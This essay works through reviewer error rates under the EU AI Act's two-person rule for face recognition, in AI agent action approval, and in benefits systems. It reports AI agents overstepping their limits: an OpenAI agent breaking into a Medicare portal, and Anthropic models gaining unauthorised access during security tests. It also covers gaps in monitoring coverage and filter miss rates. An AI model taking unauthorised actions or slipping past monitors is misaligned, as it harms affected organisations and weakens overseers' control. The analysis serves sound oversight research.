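Article 14(5) of the EU AI Act requires at least two people to verify a face recognition match before anyone acts on it, whereas airports measure how often each screener misses a threat. How much the second person helps depends on how accurate both reviewers are and how often they make the same mistake.

### What the rule covers

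The rule applies to remote biometric identification systems, which try to identify people by comparing their faces or other features with a database, typically at a distance and without their active involvement. A stadium that compares visitors' faces with photos of banned fans would be using such a system. The definition excludes systems that only confirm that people are who they claim to be, according to a recital reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu. A passport gate that compares travellers with their own passport photos would therefore not need two reviewers.

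Under the European Commission's consolidated text, two people with the "necessary competence, training and authority" must have "separately verified and confirmed" the match. An exception applies to law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, but only where EU or national law considers the requirement disproportionate. These are the uses in which a false match can lead to arrest or deportation.

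artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 73* explains that the rule exists because an incorrect match can have significant consequences. It adds that the two people may belong to the same organisation, that one of them may be the system's operator, and that automatic log entries may be enough to record their checks. Such a log can show that two people clicked "confirm", but not that either of them looked carefully.

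The AI's error here is a false match. A reviewer who confirms one has missed the error, and a reviewer who rejects a true match has raised a false alarm.

### How often people accept the wrong face

People easily recognise someone they know, but find it much harder to tell whether two photos show the same stranger. Fysh and Bindemann (2018), in *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*, note that error rates can reach 20% even with high-quality photos taken in good light.

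Professionals are not necessarily better than untrained people at matching faces. In *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching*, White, Kemp and colleagues (2014) tested 30 officers at the Sydney passport office. Officers had ten seconds to decide whether a photo on a laptop showed the student at their desk or a similar-looking student. They accepted 14% of the wrong photos and rejected 6% of the right ones, which gives a d′ of about 2.6. More experienced officers were no more accurate, and in a later test of photo comparison, officers did about as well as students. White and colleagues point out that officers rarely learn whether their decisions were right.

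The 14% miss rate is for face matching without an algorithm. Checking an algorithm's matches is probably harder, because face recognition software can search millions of photos for the closest lookalikes, while the impostors in Sydney came from a small and varied group of students.

White, Dunn and colleagues (2015), in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, tested this harder task. Software searched more than a million Australian passport photos and displayed the eight faces most similar to an applicant's. In half the lists, the researchers replaced one of the eight with an earlier photo of the applicant. Participants had to find that photo or report that it was absent:

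| Group | Participants | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Students and members of the public | 48 | 48% |
| Passport staff who check such lists at work | 24 | 48% |
| Specialist facial examiners | 7 | 69% |

The examiners overlooked the applicant's photo as often as everyone else did, but they were less likely to choose the wrong person, which is the mistake Article 14(5) is meant to prevent. With only seven examiners, the experiment could not establish whether their advantage came from training or natural ability.

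*Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* (Mueller, Hancock and colleagues, 2024) reports that examiners and "super-recognisers", people with an unusual talent for faces, reliably do well on face-matching tasks. It also describes an experiment by Papesh and Goldinger in which people missed a larger share of mismatches when mismatches were rare, as in baggage screening. Participants missed 25% of mismatches when half the pairs showed different people, and almost 50% when only 10% did.

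### What a second reviewer adds

Suppose each reviewer confirms 20% of false matches. If their mistakes are independent, both confirm the same false match in 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of cases, so the second reviewer cuts misses by four-fifths.

Now suppose that 30% of each reviewer's misses have a cause that affects both of them, such as a blurred photo. Those cases get past both reviewers, and only the remaining misses are independent. If m is the miss rate of each reviewer and s is the share of misses with a shared cause:

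joint miss rate = s × m + [(1 − s) × m]²

This gives 0.3 × 0.2 + (0.7 × 0.2)² = 0.06 + 0.02, or about 8%. That is twice the rate for independent reviewers, though still much better than 20%. Adding more people then achieves very little:

| Share of misses with a shared cause | One reviewer | Two reviewers | Three reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 4% | 0.8% |
| 30% | 20% | 8% | 6.3% |
| 50% | 20% | 11% | 10.1% |
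| All | 20% | 20% | 20% |

If each reviewer has a 20% miss rate and 30% of those misses are shared by all reviewers, adding reviewers cannot bring the joint miss rate below 6%. Two reviewers with a 10% miss rate each would reach about 3.5%, so halving each reviewer's miss rate would help more than adding reviewers.

A second reviewer also increases false alarms, because one objection is enough to stop a match. If two reviewers performed like the Sydney officers and made independent mistakes, they would confirm only about 2% of false matches but reject about 12% of true ones, compared with 6% for a single reviewer.

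### Why two reviewers make the same mistake

The most obvious shared cause is a poor image, because a second reviewer can't see details that the photo doesn't contain. In November 2026, the police inspectorate for England and Wales found that some users had searched with blurred photos or photos containing several faces, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which draws on a Guardian article.

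Mueller and colleagues note that people and algorithms tend to find the same pairs of faces difficult, even with a good image. The false matches that reach reviewers therefore probably include many that would fool them too.

Another shared cause of error is the algorithm's answer. In *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020) asked volunteers to judge 12 pairs of faces. Some volunteers saw each pair labelled "same person" or "different people", and each pair carried each label equally often. Volunteers mistook different people for the same person in 25% of cases labelled "same", 17% of cases labelled "different" and 19% of cases with no label. The labels did not measurably affect d′, but they shifted the volunteers' criterion, so volunteers needed less evidence to accept a match that a person or algorithm had already declared.

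A face recognition algorithm may influence people more when the image is poor. In *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions*, Barragan, Howard and colleagues (2022) found that the algorithm's answer swayed people more when the faces were masked.

Asking reviewers to decide before they see the algorithm's answer does not solve the problem if they can still change their minds. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025), 129 people judged pairs of faces alone, saw the answer of a system that was right 92.3% of the time, then gave a final answer. The system was wrong in 774 cases, and in 138 of them (18%) a participant abandoned a correct answer to agree with it. This cut accuracy on the 774 cases by 31–45%, depending on how long the faces had been on screen. These figures imply that accuracy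 fell from about 44% to 26%, so participants finally accepted roughly three-quarters of the system's errors. The participants were laypeople, and the researchers had chosen especially difficult pairs for the errors, which included missed matches as well as false ones. Trained reviewers would probably do better.

A colleague's answer can have the same effect. Howard and colleagues told some volunteers that the labels came from a computer and others that they came from a person. Volunteers accepted more false matches when the label was "same" than when it was "different". The difference was 8.7 percentage points for the computer's labels and 8.3 for the person's, even though more volunteers said they distrusted people's ability to identify a face than a computer's. If the second reviewer can see that a colleague has already confirmed a match, the two reviewers' mistakes are unlikely to be independent.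 Howard and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which people working in pairs did worse than they would have if their errors had been independent.

Some of these causes are easier to remove than others. An organisation can hide the first reviewer's decision from the second and lock each decision once it is made. It is harder to hide the algorithm's answer, because reviewers know they see a case only if the software found a match. Mixing in pairs that the software rejected would make its answer less obvious. Showing the algorithm's similarity score may also help. In the experiments by Mueller and colleagues, people who saw the score leaned less towards declaring a match, and were less overconfident on difficult pairs, than people who saw only "match" or "mismatch".

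### What the draft standard lists

The draft standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, has a clause on remote biometric identification. The contents list published by DIN gives its five headings:

- technical prevention of unreviewed identification outputs;
- review process and interface requirements;
- manual reviewer independence mechanisms;
- documentation requirements;
- manual reviewer competency requirements.

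The first heading suggests that the system itself should block a match until the reviewers have checked it, which would be more reliable than an instruction to staff. The heading on independence addresses the main weakness in the arithmetic, but its effect will depend on whether the clause requires reviewers to have separate screens and their decisions to be hidden from each other, or only requires two user accounts. "Competency" could mean a course certificate or a minimum score on a face-matching test. The Sydney results support requiring a test, because nearly all the officers had completed training in comparing faces and still did no better than students.

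The companion draft on logging has a heading for the people involved in a review, so the records may at least identify who confirmed each match. AESIA's Spanish guide treats the rule as procedural and calls only for a process that ensures two separate verifications.

### A false match that a witness confirmed

In August 2024, police in Florida arrested Robert Dillon, 52, for allegedly trying to lure a child at a fast-food restaurant more than 300 miles from his home. According to the ACLU of Florida's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest*, a sheriff's office employee had run grainy surveillance photos through face recognition software, which suggested Dillon as a possible match. A restaurant employee then picked his photo out of a lineup, and police used the match and the identification to obtain an arrest warrant. Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks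 lawsuit from Florida man* reports that the software gave a similarity score of 93%. This score measures the similarity the software calculates between two faces, not the probability that they belong to the same person.

The software had selected Dillon because he resembled the man in the footage, so the witness's confirmation only appeared to be independent. ACLU of Georgia's *More than a dozen wrongful arrests due to police reliance* explains that witnesses tend to pick the lookalike when the others in the lineup resemble the suspect less, and attributes at least seven wrongful arrests to this problem. Dillon sued in June 2026. ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026) also alleges that police concealed evidence that he could not have committed the crime, so the failure may have involved more than face matching.

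Two trained reviewers comparing the same grainy photo with the same lookalike would face much the same difficulty as the witness in Florida, although a witness is not a trained reviewer and the AI Act does not apply there. New evidence is more likely to expose the mistake than a second review of the same photo. In England, police arrested Alvi Choudhury for a burglary after officers had reviewed and accepted a false match. His solicitor, Gould (2026), writes in *How My Client Alvi Choudhury Was Wrongfully Arrested* that the officers who came to interview Choudhury quickly agreed that he was not the man in the picture. By then he had spent almost ten hours in custody. The interviewing officers could see him in person, while their colleagues had relied on a photo taken more than four years before the crime.

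### A headcount or an error rate

An inspector can check compliance with the two-person rule from logs, organisations can comply without running a test, and the second person reduces misses even when some mistakes have a shared cause. But any qualified pair satisfies the rule, even though White and colleagues found that some people matched faces perfectly while others scored below 70%. Two reviewers who each miss 30% of false matches, with 30% of those misses due to a shared cause, would together confirm about 13% of false matches. One reviewer who misses 10% would protect people better, but only the pair would satisfy Article 14(5).

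A limit on the pair's joint miss rate would remove this anomaly. Face matching is well suited to measurement because testers can use photos of volunteers whose identities they know. White and colleagues already suggest inserting known matches into the lists that staff check at work. To measure how often reviewers confirm false matches, testers would insert lookalikes found by the same software. If a pair stopped all 59 out of 59 false matches, testers could be 95% confident that its joint miss rate was below 5%.

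The test would have to have both reviewers follow the normal process, with typical images and the algorithm's answer on screen. Testing them separately and multiplying their miss rates would assume that their errors are independent, which is the least certain part of the calculation. The law would also need to limit how many true matches the pair may reject, and testers should check the results separately for different groups. Gould cites British government figures in which the false positive rate of police face recognition was 5.3% for Asian men and 0% for white men, so an acceptable average could hide a high risk for some people.

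Under these conditions, a maximum error rate would probably protect people better than a minimum number of reviewers. But if one reviewer could qualify by passing an easy test with clear photos, an organisation might drop the second reviewer and confirm more false matches than it does now. Keeping the two-person rule and adding the test would be safer.

Neither rule limits how many false matches the software produces, so even a good pair of reviewers could confirm many of them. For arrests, requiring separate evidence would guard against errors that both reviewers miss. In November 2026, a federal judge in Kentucky ruled that the US constitution forbids arrests based only on an "uncorroborated conclusion by AI", as ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports. The department of the detective in that case already had a policy of treating matches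 only as leads, but the lawsuit alleges that he failed to verify the suspect's identity. So someone also needs to check that officers follow a corroboration rule, especially where a government has used the exception in Article 14(5) to drop the second reviewer.

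## AI agents: approving actions at high volume

Article 14(5) requires two people to check every face recognition match. That would be impractical for software agents, AI systems that take many actions on a computer to complete a task. A programmer who approves an agent's actions one by one may face dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day, according to Anthropic's post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic has replaced much of this approval in Claude Code, its programming agent, with an automated filter. The filter catches far more harmful actions than people do in Anthropic's tests, but at high volume even a small miss rate means that some regularly get through.

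### What an approval rate reveals

Claude Code originally asked users for permission before running a command or changing a file. Users accepted 93% of these requests according to Anthropic's March 2026 post *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to the August post. Neither post reports how long users took to decide.

Such figures are almost useless for estimating misses, though they may suggest that users approve without looking. With base rate p, miss rate m and false alarm rate f, the approval rate is pm + (1 − p)(1 − f). Suppose one request in 100,000 is harmful, and two users reject harmless requests equally often. If one user catches every harmful request and the other misses all of them, their approval rates will differ by only 0.001 percentage points. The approval rate therefore depends mostly on how often users reject harmless requests. It proves that users missed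 some harmful requests only if there were more harmful requests than rejections. For example, if 5% of requests were harmful and users rejected 3% of all requests, they must have approved at least two in every five harmful ones.

The rise from 93% to 97% is just as hard to interpret, because users may have become less careful or the agent may have proposed better commands. Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents before starting work. Users evidently read some of what they are asked to approve, although they may reject a plan only because they want something else.

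Experienced users often let an agent run without approving individual actions. jc-aiwiki, a site that summarises Anthropic's research on agent autonomy, reports that new users do this in about 20% of sessions and the most experienced in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often (about 9%, compared with 5% for new users). They may have switched from approving each action to watching for trouble, in which case their approval rate would leave out most of their oversight.

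### A test with planted commands

To measure misses directly, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not that the study was about approvals.

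Testers rejected 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, a miss rate of 86%, compared with 33% for the clinicians who read knee scans. They caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic attributes such lapses to habit. Without the testers' false alarm rate, we cannot tell whether they became worse at recognizing dangerous commands or more reluctant to reject any command.

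The filter blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands, and its performance did not decline during a session. The developer Simon Willison accepts that constant requests wear people down, but points out that the filter let 11% of the dangerous commands through.

The study probably exaggerates how careless users are, since the testers worked in an artificial environment and had no code of their own to lose. Anthropic also sells the product and had an interest in showing that the filter beats manual approval. But the gap is very large, and even if programmers at work caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers, they would still miss 59%.

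### Error rates of the automated filter

The filter does not examine everything. Claude Code can read files and edit those in the user's project without a check, partly because users can review and undo such edits. Most other actions, including shell commands and web requests, go through a quick first stage that leans towards blocking. A slower second stage then reconsiders whatever the first has flagged. Anthropic measured both in March:

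| | Harmless actions blocked | Real dangerous actions missed | Simulated data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most of the false alarms but also increases the number of dangerous actions that get through. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the filter had identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as authorised by the user.

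The 17% comes from only 52 actions, so the true rate could be from about 8% to 30%. The sample also includes only actions that an employee refused or someone flagged later. Any dangerous actions that nobody noticed are missing, and the filter may also be more likely to miss them.

Other tests have produced very different miss rates. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested the filter with simulated attacks, and the filter's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic improved it. Anthropic warns that 7% is not the miss rate on real traffic, because Apollo designed the attacks to find weaknesses. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises an outside test of 128 deliberately ambiguous requests, in which the filter missed 81% of the actions it should have stopped. A company that reports a miss rate therefore also needs to describe the actions it tested.

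### A million actions a day

Suppose a company's agents take a million actions a day and one in 100,000 is harmful. That makes ten harmful actions a day. A check with a 10% miss rate would let through one of them a day on average, or 365 a year.

By comparison, a clinic doctor who reviews 50 AI reports a day, 2% of them wrong, sees one error a day. If the doctor misses 10% of errors, one gets through every ten days. The agents' error rate per action is 2,000 times lower, but ten times as many of their errors get through.

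Instead of borrowing the clinic's percentage, the company could start with the number of misses it can accept, as a fuel depot does with fires:

tolerable miss rate = tolerable number of misses ÷ number of harmful actions

With 3,650 harmful actions a year, keeping misses to one a month requires a miss rate of about 0.33%, and keeping them to one a year requires about 0.027%. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.027%, the check would have to catch about 10,900 seeded errors in a row. A company could test software on that many errors, but it could hardly test one person on them.

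False alarms also increase with volume. If the March figures applied to all million actions, the first stage alone would wrongly block about 85,000 a day and miss 0.7 harmful ones. Both stages together would wrongly block 4,000 and miss 1.7. Adding the second stage would therefore prevent 81,000 wrong blocks a day but let through about one more harmful action. Anthropic says that the agent usually has to retry once after a wrong block, so adding the second stage is worthwhile only if an average missed action does less harm than about 80,000 retries.

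The assumed base rate matters as much as the miss rate, and it varies widely. In hacking tests run by the UK government's AI Security Institute, the model Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The model had internet access, and some of the usual safeguards were off. By contrast, Anthropic found only four serious incidents when it searched about 481 million transcripts from its own tests, training and other internal work. A miss rate that is tolerable in Anthropic's internal work could be disastrous under the conditions of the institute's tests.

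### Why severity matters more than the average

An average miss rate treats a deleted scratch file and a deleted customer database as equal. Suppose that 3,600 of the company's 3,650 harmful actions a year each cost €100 to repair, and the other 50 each cost €1 million. Two checks might perform like this:

| | Minor actions missed | Serious actions missed | Overall miss rate | Yearly cost of misses |
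|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check A | 360 (10%) | 5 (10%) | 10% | €5.04 million |
| Check B | 720 (20%) | 1 (2%) | 20% | €1.07 million |

Check B has twice the miss rate of check A but lets through about a fifth as much damage. A 10% limit on the average miss rate would approve check A and reject check B. Separate limits for minor and serious actions would avoid this, although the rarest and worst actions would be the hardest to collect for a test.

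Anthropic used an AI model to grade harm in real sessions from 0, for a reversible action on the user's own machine, to 10, for irreversible damage to a whole company. Deleting rows from a live database scored 7. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety system had already flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained an action scoring 7 or more that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the filter. Users were not randomly assigned to either method, so some of the difference may reflect differences in the work they were doing.

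Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. This makes sense if they review only a few and do it carefully, but the testers' results give little reason to expect careful review when a serious request appears among hundreds of routine ones.

### Whose misses a test counts

Once a filter and a person share the work, a miss rate can describe the filter, the person or both. The planted-command study allows all three, because the testers and the filter judged the same commands:

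| | Filter blocked | Filter allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Having a person also approve every action that the filter allowed would have cut the joint miss rate only from 11% to 10.4%. Testers caught six of the 116 dangerous commands in that group, or about 5%, compared with 15% of those the filter blocked. Dangerous commands that the filter allows apparently tend to look harmless to people too. A person who saw fewer requests might pay closer attention, but harmful ones would also be rarer, which makes people miss a larger share of them.

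Claude Code uses people differently. When the filter blocks an action, the agent normally looks for a safer way to continue, and the user takes over only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. Consider a simpler version in which a person decides every case the filter flags and never sees the rest. An action gets through if the filter misses it, or if the filter flags it and the person approves it:

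joint miss rate = filter's miss rate + (1 − filter's miss rate) × person's miss rate

If a filter misses 11% of harmful actions and the person reviewing the ones it flags misses 10% of those, together they miss about 20%. Even a perfect reviewer could not bring that below 11%. A company that tested only the reviewer would report a miss rate of 10%, about half the true figure.

Testers therefore need to insert some harmful actions before the filter, to measure the combined miss rate of the filter and the person, and others directly into the person's queue, to measure the person's own miss rate. The queue should contain a realistic share of harmless actions. At a million actions a day and the March error rates, the filter would flag about eight harmful actions and 4,000 harmless ones, so roughly one in 480 actions in the queue would be harmful.

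Some actions are never checked. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, estimated that only about 75% to 94% of the traffic from OpenAI's stronger internal agents was eligible for monitoring, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026). If monitoring missed 10% of the harmful actions it covered, and harmful actions were spread evenly, the overall miss rate would be 15% to 33%. Manual approval also leaves some actions unchecked, since a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission requests turned off.

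### Incidents that companies found late

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent that was researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It accessed non-public files, as Coker (2026), in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, reports. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient-level records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the delays from documents tabled in the Australian parliament:

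| Date | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaches the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the incident by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails the agency responsible for Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff read the email | 84 |

OpenAI found the breach during a retrospective review of billions of agent runs. A miss rate with no time limit would count the breach as caught, even though the agent had finished almost two months earlier. OpenAI then took another 29 days to disclose it, a delay that a detection target alone would not have shortened. OpenAI said it had wanted to finish its investigation before giving a detailed account, but accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026).

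Detection can be much faster. *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* (Rein, 2026) cites another OpenAI incident in which monitoring flagged an agent within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the case three minutes later. But the run continued for another two and a half hours. An agent that acts every ten seconds could take 900 actions in that time.

A filter can keep an incident from reaching later reviewers. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four cases in which Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to real systems during security tests. Anthropic found three by scanning about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it thought the model might have had internet access. The search that selected those transcripts had missed some, and the missed transcripts contained the fourth incident, which happened in January and which Anthropic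 discovered in August.

Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access and passed 9.2 million transcripts, about 2%, to a Claude model for review. The review found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. This result is reassuring but weak as a test of detection, because a search that misses half of all incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time. Anthropic had also already found these four, so they may have been easier to find than any that remain.

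### METR's doubts about detection

Anthropic concluded in its August 2026 risk report that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models pursuing unintended goals was low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that claim for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities and less because of safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

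A company cannot tell how many serious incidents it has had from the number its monitoring finds, unless it also has evidence of how well the monitoring detects them. If monitoring finds four incidents, there may have been four in total, or about 40 if it misses 90% of them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes evaluations of the company's automated monitoring, but METR thought the monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, based on examples withheld from the public version.

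The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but METR says that the company removed nothing and that the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. The reviewers' doubts mean that Anthropic's low risk estimate depends heavily on the models' limited capabilities, which could change with the next model, though these doubts do not show that the risk is high.

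## Deriving a miss rate for an AI system, step by step

For AI agents, the tolerable miss rate was the number of misses a company could accept divided by the number of harmful actions its agents took. The same division works for any AI system with countable errors, but choosing the numbers is the difficult part. This section works through the example of a public benefits system, partly because US authorities have already set error limits for officials who decide benefit claims.

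State agencies in the US decide who qualifies for federal disability benefits. The Social Security Administration's *Performance accuracy standard* requires at least 90.6% of an agency's cases to need no correction or further evidence, and sets a target of 97%. An agency that falls below the minimum can lose some or all of the work, according to the Administration's *Standards of performance*.

In the 1970s, the US government set tolerable error rates for welfare payments and planned to withhold money from states that exceeded them. The limits were 3% for payments to ineligible families and 5% for overpayments. In *State of Maryland v. Mathews* (1976), a federal district court struck down both limits because officials had chosen them without a supporting study. The court accepted that the government could set limits that had a factual basis. The cabinet secretary responsible had thought the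 limits attainable and acceptable to the public, but in the first half of 1975 only nine states met the 3% limit and only two met the 5% limit. The penalty also didn't count underpayments, so a state could have reduced it by refusing doubtful claims.

### The cases compared

| Case | What counts | Who or what has to meet the number | Source of the number | Test | Consequence of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
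| Fuel depots | Failures to act on demand | Equipment, and operators if the company relies on them | Tolerable frequency of accidents | Regular equipment tests; mostly estimates for people | More or better protection |
| Retinopathy device | Missed disease and false alarms | The device | Goals that the researchers discussed with the regulator | Trial with 900 patients | No proof that the device works well enough |
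| US mammogram readers | Missed cancers, recalls and related measures | Individual doctors | Panel of ten experts | Screening records and later cancers | Advice to consider more training |
| English breast screening | Interval cancers, recalls and cancers found | Screening services | Trial results and current performance | National records | Investigation and support |
| Swedish AI screening trial | Interval cancers | Radiologists and AI together | Current practice plus a 20% margin | Randomised trial | No proof that AI is safe to adopt |
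| Airport screening | Missed false threats | Individual screeners | Secret | Inserted images and undercover tests | Retraining, possible removal from duty |
| Face recognition in the EU | People who confirm a match | The organisation using the system | Legislators' choice | Log entries | No action on the match |
| US disability benefits | Cases that need more work | State agencies | Federal regulation | Review of case files | Possible loss of the work |
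| US welfare payments, 1970s | Wrong payments | States | Officials' view of what was attainable | Investigation of sampled cases | Loss of federal money, until the court intervened |

Only the fuel depots start from how much harm they can tolerate. Most of the numbers for people come from expert opinion or from what people already achieve. Consequences also tend to be milder where results are slow or uncertain. Breast screening programmes wait years to count their misses and respond with investigation or training. Airports and the disability programme get results much sooner, from inserted images and case files, and can take people or agencies off the job. A regulator that wants serious consequences for poor oversight therefore needs a test that produces reliable results quickly.

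### Four routes to a number

The sources of these numbers suggest four ways to set a miss rate: working back from tolerable harm, asking an expert panel for a minimum, requiring parity with current practice, and copying what good performers achieve. *Approaches to Acceptable Risk* (Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and colleagues, 1980), a report for the US nuclear regulator, assessed similar methods and concluded that none is free of value judgements. It also concluded that choosing between them is political, because each tends to favour particular interests and solutions.

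Deriving a miss rate from a tolerable level of harm suits systems whose errors do countable harm, such as fires or wrongful refusals. Someone has to decide how much harm is tolerable, and the arithmetic can make that decision look technical. HSE describes two principles for deciding this. The first is that everybody has a right to the same basic protection, so no person's risk may exceed a fixed limit. This can lead regulators to plan for unrealistic worst cases. The second is that a company adds protection for as long as the benefits justify the cost, which puts no upper limit on any one person's risk. A limit on total yearly harm has the same weakness. An agency that tolerates 300 wrongful refusals a year would meet its limit even if all 300 fell on disabled applicants.

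An expert panel is more practical when nobody can trace harm to particular misses but experienced people can recognise competent work. One such panel chose a minimum sensitivity of 75% for mammogram readers. The later update, *Criteria for identifying radiologists with acceptable screening mammography interpretive performance*, is a better model for AI oversight because it combines sensitivity with specificity. In both cases, experts decided how much they could fairly expect of their colleagues. Using their standard means assuming that it is also fair to patients, who had no say in it.

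If an AI system replaces an existing process, the simplest requirement is that it leave no more errors than before. Checking this requires good records of the old process, which many organisations lack. The requirement also assumes that the old level of harm was acceptable, when people may only have put up with it, and that it makes no difference who suffers the harm. If an AI system wrongly refuses as many people as caseworkers did, but most of them are now people with irregular earnings, it meets the requirement while leaving that group much worse off.

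A standard based on good performers is useful where people doing similar work get very different results, because the best results show what is possible. The government's consultants in the welfare case recommended limits that some states already met and others could reasonably hope to reach. But such a standard treats whatever the best people achieve as good enough. If the best reviewers miss 20% of wrongful refusals, a 20% limit is attainable but may still leave too many families without money. This kind of standard can also demand too much. HSE points out that requiring the best available controls everywhere would make furniture makers keep their workshops as clean as medicine factories.

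Fischhoff and colleagues recommend using several methods together. For AI oversight, a regulator could work back from harm to a limit on the miss rate, then check whether good overseers can meet it. If they can't, the AI system or the way people use it has to change. Relaxing the limit to match what overseers can do would put convenience ahead of the people the system harms.

### The formula and a benefits system

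The formula has four inputs:

tolerable miss rate = T ÷ (N × e × h)

T is the tolerable number of harms a year, N is the number of decisions the system makes a year, e is the AI's error rate, and h is the chance that an uncorrected error does harm. Multiplying N, e and h gives the number of harms a year that would occur if nobody checked the decisions. Dividing T by that number gives the tolerable miss rate, which is the largest share of errors that oversight can miss while still meeting the target. Engineers use the same division to find the probability of failure on demand (PFD) of a safety function. If the result is 100% or more, the system meets the target without any oversight.

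Suppose a benefits system makes 200,000 decisions a year and 1.5% of them are wrongful refusals. That makes 3,000 people who should have received money and did not. The agency counts every such refusal as a harm, so h is 1, and it decides that at most 300 may stand:

300 ÷ (200,000 × 0.015 × 1) = 10%

The overseers may therefore miss one wrongful refusal in ten. If they miss 30%, similar to the clinicians who read knee scans, 900 refusals will stand. The agency could add a second reviewer or improve the AI:

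| Arrangement | Wrongful refusals by the AI | Miss rate | Refusals that stand |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 3,000 | 30% | 900 |
| Two reviewers, independent mistakes | 3,000 | 9% | 270 |
| Two reviewers, 30% of misses with a shared cause | 3,000 | 13% | About 400 |
| One reviewer, better AI (0.5% error rate) | 1,000 | 30% | 300 |
| Same, but the reviewer misses more because errors are rarer | 1,000 | 40% | 400 |

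The second reviewer brings the system within the limit only if the two people's mistakes are nearly independent. Real reviewers' mistakes may overlap much more than the table assumes. Von Euler-Chelpin, Lillholm and colleagues (2018), in *Screening mammography*, studied 54,808 women in Denmark whose mammograms two radiologists had read separately. Of 578 cancers that doctors found at screening or in the following two years, one reader missed 199 and the other missed 222. If their misses had been independent, they would have missed about 76 of the same cancers. The published counts imply that they missed 144 of the same cancers. The readers settled their disagreements by discussion, sometimes with a third reader, and dismissed another 18 cancers that one of them had flagged.

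On those figures, more than 60% of each reader's misses had a shared cause. Many of the cancers had probably left no visible sign on the image. Benefits reviewers could have a similar problem if a claimant's file lacks the document that proves the claim. With as much overlap as in Denmark, about 600 wrongful refusals would stand, twice the limit. Danish practice also shows that the rule for disagreements matters. A second reviewer would help the agency less if a colleague could talk them out of a correct objection.

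The better AI meets the limit exactly, so the system would exceed it if reviewers became less suspicious as errors got rarer and missed a larger share of them. The agency would have to measure the miss rate again after the improvement.

Other methods would give the same system different limits. If caseworkers wrongly refused 600 people a year before the AI was introduced, parity with that record would allow a miss rate of 20%. A panel that adopted the minimum detection rate for mammogram readers would allow a miss rate of 25%, which would leave 750 wrongful refusals a year uncorrected.

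### A procedure in ten steps

1. Define the error. The definition should state who determines the right answer and by when a correction must take effect. In the US disability programme, a missing piece of medical evidence counts as an error even if it would not have changed the decision. The programme's target of 97% on this measure corresponds to 99% of decisions being correct, so the choice of definition changes the error rate threefold. The benefits agency might count any refusal that a caseworker with the full file would have granted, unless someone corrects it before the first payment is due.

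2. Grade the errors by severity. Suppose 100 of the 3,000 wrongful refusals could cost a family its home, and the agency will tolerate two of those. The limit for them is 2%, whereas the general limit of 10% would let ten through. *AI and Human Oversight* (2025) proposes matching the type of oversight to the level of risk, with a person approving each output at medium to medium-high risk and supervising a largely autonomous system at lower risk. This helps an organisation choose who checks what, but it does not tell the reviewers how many errors they may miss.

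3. Set T and say who decides it. The company that sells the system has a financial interest in a high T, so a public body should choose it after hearing from claimants, and should publish its reasons. HSE describes its own limits as the result of deliberation and negotiation, and it accepts that public concern can outweigh the arithmetic. After four young people died in a canoeing accident at Lyme Bay in 1993, Britain began to license providers of adventure activities, even though deaths had been rare. For comparison, 300 wrongful refusals are 0.15% of the system's decisions. The American disability target implies that about 1% of decisions are wrong, although that figure includes wrongful awards.

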